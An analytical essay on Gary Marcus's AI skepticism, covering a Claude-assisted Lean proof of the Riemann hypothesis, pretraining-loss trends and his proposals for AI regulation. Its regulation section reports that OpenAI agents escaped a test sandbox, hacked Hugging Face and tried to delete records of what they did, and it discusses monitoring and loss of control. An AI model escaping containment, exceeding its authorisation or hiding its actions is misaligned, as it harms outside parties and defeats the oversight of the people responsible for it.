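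Lean played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved a generalized version with Anthropic's Claude models. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson's title is a jab at a well-known dismissal of language models as parrots. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that members of the Lean community verified the proof. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

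In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. He pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. Few other fields have anything like it. Marcus compared the achievement to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he described as brute force that did not generalize to much else.

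The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because IBM built that machine for chess, and it could not play checkers, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming. Lean also does not come up with a proof by itself. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason not to credit AI alone, but Claude still contributed reasoning.

Marcus has a stronger case when he says that mathematics is unusual because a computer can verify the answers. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. If he is right, progress in fields such as medicine and business should lag well behind.

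De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof should give people insight. Marcus likewise notes that the AI's proof has yielded no general lessons so far. This is a reasonable worry about the result's value to mathematicians, but it gives no reason to doubt that the reasoning is correct.

In 2020, Marcus cited a mathematical learning system that could add as many as six 1s together but failed at seven. Two years later, he suggested that deep learning might be close to diminishing returns and that reasoning was one of its weaknesses. As a forecast about deep learning in general, this was wrong. Judging a narrower claim about scaling alone would require different evidence.

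### Has pretraining hit a wall?

Some of that evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Its measure, log-perplexity, is also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". A tester records the probability that the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), then calculates:

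log-perplexity = −(sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

Lower is better. OpenAI tested on text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives three of the figures, and the last column below shows them as average probabilities (geometric means).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
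|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The improvement was far from steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

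The slow years give Marcus some support. If the loss fell by 0.022 a year, three years of work would reduce it by only about 0.07, so he had reason to complain in early 2025 that pure scaling was disappointing. But the slowdown ended, and the claim that pretraining had hit a lasting wall has failed. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the earlier slowdown was a problem at one company rather than a limit of the method.

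The claim about pure scaling holds up better, because OpenAI's chart does not show how much computing power each model used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. His account supports Marcus's view that more data and computing power would not be enough. It does not show that researchers needed symbols, since better algorithms can also mean better deep learning.

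Marcus also objected in 2022 that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding. OpenAI's chief scientist takes nearly the opposite view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Models produced groundbreaking mathematics as their loss fell, which fits this view, but Kaplan notes that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

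Loss and ability can also diverge. METR found that two indexes of general capability did not show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which a test of single-token prediction would not capture. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of one of these indexes had already roughly doubled in 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason before answering. Marcus was therefore right that prediction is an incomplete measure and that some progress would need new techniques.

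### Does using Lean make a language model a hybrid?

Claude and Lean together are a hybrid in the ordinary sense, since Claude is a neural network and Lean is a symbolic program. Their success counts against Hinton's dismissal of hybrids. It also fits Marcus's 2022 argument that symbolic programs are valuable partly because engineers can formally verify them.

But many of Marcus's opponents never denied that symbolic tools are useful. In the MIT Technology Review discussion, Danny Lange, then head of AI at the software company Unity, said the real difference was whether engineers give intelligence to a system or the system learns it. On that question, the Riemann proof supports Marcus's opponents at least as much as it supports him. Claude learned to write Lean, a symbolic language, from training rather than from explicitly programmed rules, much as Browning and LeCun had argued a network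 could.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus suggested a stricter test: look inside a successful network and see whether its parts correspond to variables and operations on them. He wrote that if they do, the network is a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks, whatever its designers intended, and if none do, it is a defeat for symbol manipulation. This is a fair test of whether intelligence needs symbols, but it would not tell engineers whether to build them in, because a network might have learned them without help.

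To settle that, the two sides would have to predict different results from the same experiment. Researchers could train two similar models with equal computing power, using Lean to check only one model's answers during training, and then test both without Lean on new proofs and on problems in medicine or law. Marcus should predict that the model trained without Lean will remain unreliable at proofs however large it grows, and that the other model's advantage will mostly disappear outside mathematics. People who think networks can learn to reason should predict that the gap in mathematics will shrink with scale and that the skill will carry over to other fields.

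In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI would develop from the deep learning behind GPT-3, without a paradigm shift centered on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of the kind Marcus describes. People could still dispute the outcome, because Marcus counts DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic on the basis of a rule-based checker that is not part of the finished network. The two sides would need to agree in advance whether such a checker counts.

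## Marcus's calls for AI regulation

Marcus began calling for AI regulation in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Most of his proposals rest on the idea that outside experts should check that an AI system is safe before a company releases it on a large scale, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks new medicines.

### What Marcus has proposed

In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to write shared safety rules with independent experts in the meantime. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly, but the labs carried on training.

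That May, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Hendrix (2023) published the session in *Transcript*. Marcus asked for a safety review before systems were widely released, and for an agency to monitor them afterward with the power to recall them.

He gave more detail four weeks later, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). A company planning a large-scale release would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. After a release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation.

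Marcus also wanted a national AI agency to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the law, and a global one to coordinate policy between countries. Companies would have to license and watermark the generative systems they deployed, so that people could trace harm to its source. He suggested that, after a deadline of perhaps three years, "black box" systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to copyrighted work.

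Marcus didn't say how many users make a release "large-scale" or how often a system may fail and still pass, both of which a regulator would need to know. He admitted he was no expert on the structure of agencies, and offered the FDA's organization chart as a starting point.

Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in September 2024. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a passage in which he complains that AI companies want the public to bear the harm from their products, such as kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel". He wants companies to be liable for such harm and again calls for independent oversight and an AI agency.

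In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, Marcus counted 1,200 state and federal AI bills as of 2026, about 150 of them already law, but he saw no coherent policy. He and two co-authors had just published a Fortune essay, *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026). They wrote it mainly to help lawmakers ask the right questions in the right order, rather than to favor one bill.

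News later broke that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Some had tried to delete records of what they did. In a PBS interview on August 31, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris), Marcus asked for standards that change over time, as in finance. Companies would have to monitor their agents and make sure that their "sandboxes", which are meant to keep agents off the internet, work. Companies that ignored the standards and caused harm would face criminal liability.

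Marcus objected to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that a permanent, unilateral ban would leave the US behind, and that the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities. He was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. He preferred wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which companies could develop stronger systems only after convincing an independent authority that they could control them.

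At the end of September, President Trump signed an agreement that sets out voluntary steps for AI companies and largely lets them police themselves, as Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. PBS News (2026) reported Marcus's response in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*. He had already explained his reasons in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and he thought trusting such companies was like asking cigarette makers to make their own safety decisions.

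In December, he told a conference in Dubai that Altman should not be the one to decide whether a new model is safe. He called for an international framework based on the FDA, partly to stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

| Proposal | Who would oversee AI | What they would check | When |
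|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Labs and independent experts, or governments if labs refused | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Before further training |
| Senate testimony and replies, 2023 | A national agency and outside experts | The company's safety case, then actual harms | Before and after large-scale release |
| *Taming Silicon Valley*, 2024 | An agency, independent experts and the courts | Risks, and harm to the public | Before and after release |
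| PBS interview, August 2026 | Not specified, apart from criminal liability | Monitoring and sandboxes | While agents are running |
| Aguirre's wording, September 2026 | An independent authority | Alignment, control and oversight | Before developing stronger systems |
| Dubai speech, December 2026 | An international regulator | Benefits and risks of new models | Before release, if it follows the FDA |

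### Why regulate a technology that works badly?

If deep learning is as limited as Marcus says, it isn't obvious why governments should hurry to regulate it. The journalist Casey Newton came close to this objection in a late 2024 essay that contrasted the view that AI "is fake and sucks" with mounting evidence that it is "real and dangerous". Newton acknowledged that Marcus doesn't exactly hold the first view, but thought Marcus's arguments were useful to people who do.

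Marcus gave two reasons for regulating AI in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. The first is that a stupid system can still be dangerous. A system with no grasp of facts can produce propaganda, and one that makes things up might help to aim a weapon. The second is that he could be wrong about large language models reaching diminishing returns. He would bet a lot on that prediction, but not "the entire species". He thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason to prepare immediately, since a global treaty might take a decade.

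The first answer removes the contradiction, because wide use can turn rare failures into many injuries. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 answers would do so 1,000 times a day if people asked it 100 million medical questions a day. Marcus gave the senators a real example of a system that millions of children could use, which had coached someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

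But unreliability explains only some of the harms he worries about. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he lists deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking, among others. In most of these cases the AI does what its user wants. A more capable system would write more convincing phishing emails, and even a system with perfectly accurate information could write false propaganda on request.

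OpenAI's agents were unreliable in the Hugging Face attack, but they were dangerous because they were good at hacking. Marcus told PBS that AI systems were getting more powerful but were "not actually that smart" and could not really understand an instruction not to steal credentials. The second claim is doubtful, because he himself quoted a message in which the system described its attack as "arguably unauthorized". The message doesn't prove understanding, but it suggests that the system could recognize the restriction and failed to respect it.

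Marcus's second answer is therefore stronger, because people can accept it even if they think he is wrong about the technology. This matters more now that some of his forecasts about deep learning have failed.

Marcus has been less consistent about extreme risks. On September 9, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he cited a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was endorsing a warning from Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left the company. Marcus acknowledged that insiders might be exaggerating, but said it was "time to take action". A week later, he dismissed Sanders's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons as "mere speculation" and referred to Coxon's "tall tales". Although it is reasonable to take precautions against a speculative risk, it is harder to justify citing a warning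 in support of a boycott and then calling it a tall tale.

### Which proposals would suit highly capable AI

Some of the 2023 proposals make sense only if AI has the weaknesses Marcus describes. The case for his proposal to publicly fund systems that could reason about human values "rather than simply regurgitating statistics" depends on language models being unable to do so. The case for the copyright deadline depends on their being unable to trace their sources. If the systems rarely made mistakes, audits for medical misinformation would still be worth doing but would find less.

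An independent agency, a safety case and liability for harm don't depend on this premise. They would matter at least as much if AI were highly capable, because a capable system can do more damage if its makers lose control of it or someone misuses it.

The timing of the checks is a bigger problem, because the 2023 plan puts the main review before a large-scale release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. At most, the plan would have required the company to register the experiment. Aguirre's wording would close this gap because it covers development as well as release. In this respect it is closer to the open letter Marcus signed in 2023 than to Marcus's own plan for the Senate.

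The comparison with medicines also has limits, because a drug's chemical formula stays the same after its trials, while companies keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them. The post-release audits Marcus proposes would help, but a regulator would also have to decide which updates need a new review.

### Objections to the proposals

With no published record of r/MachineLearning's reaction, the best-documented objections come from politicians, companies and other commentators.

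Senator Josh Hawley told the 2023 hearing that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that nobody knew how existing law applied to things like mass-produced misinformation, but he did not address the danger of capture. He returned to the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), arguing that AI needs both regulation and liability, as aviation does. He wrote that Hawley had since come to champion both.

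That danger also worries people who want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), the journalist Timothy Noah called Trump a fool for saying that none was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Large companies can afford reviews that might ruin a small competitor, and Altman himself backed a new agency in 2023, as Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported. Marcus warned at the hearing that burdensome rules might keep out small companies while achieving little else. His main safeguard is evaluation by independent scientists, which would help only if the companies had no say in choosing them.

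Open research poses a separate difficulty for regulation. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes a letter from Stability AI, a company known for releasing models that anyone can download. The company argued that open models improve safety through transparency and encourage competition. LeCun has also said that regulating research and development would be counterproductive.

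Marcus would regulate small research deployments lightly, which partly answers this objection. But he also asked for licensing and watermarking of "all deployed generative AI systems", which would cover small developers too. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control how many people use the model or whether they remove the watermark. In his replies to the Senate, Marcus doesn't explain how a regulator should treat such a release.

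Other critics fear that regulation would slow the industry down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. The remark was not about Marcus, but it also applies to his licensing plan. Jeremy Kahn answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Trump argues that the US must not lose its lead over China. Marcus used a similar argument against the Sanders bill. International rules would address this concern, but he estimates that a treaty could take ten years.

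Marcus's technical record is disputed, which also raises doubt about whether officials should listen to him at all. Zachary Lipton and LeCun had complained that he criticized without offering solutions, though neither was discussing regulation at the time. The doubt is fair where a policy depends on his forecasts. He said in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, and a government that relied on this could be caught unprepared if he was wrong. The doubt matters much less for independent testing, because testers would measure what a system can do without relying on his judgment.

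Several people who disagree with Marcus about the technology have reached similar conclusions about oversight. Newton has criticized Marcus but wrote that he agreed with much of what Marcus had told the Wall Street Journal, "including that AI needs a dedicated regulator". Coxon, whose view of AI's abilities is far more alarming than Marcus's, told the New York City Council in October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He also called for greater oversight.
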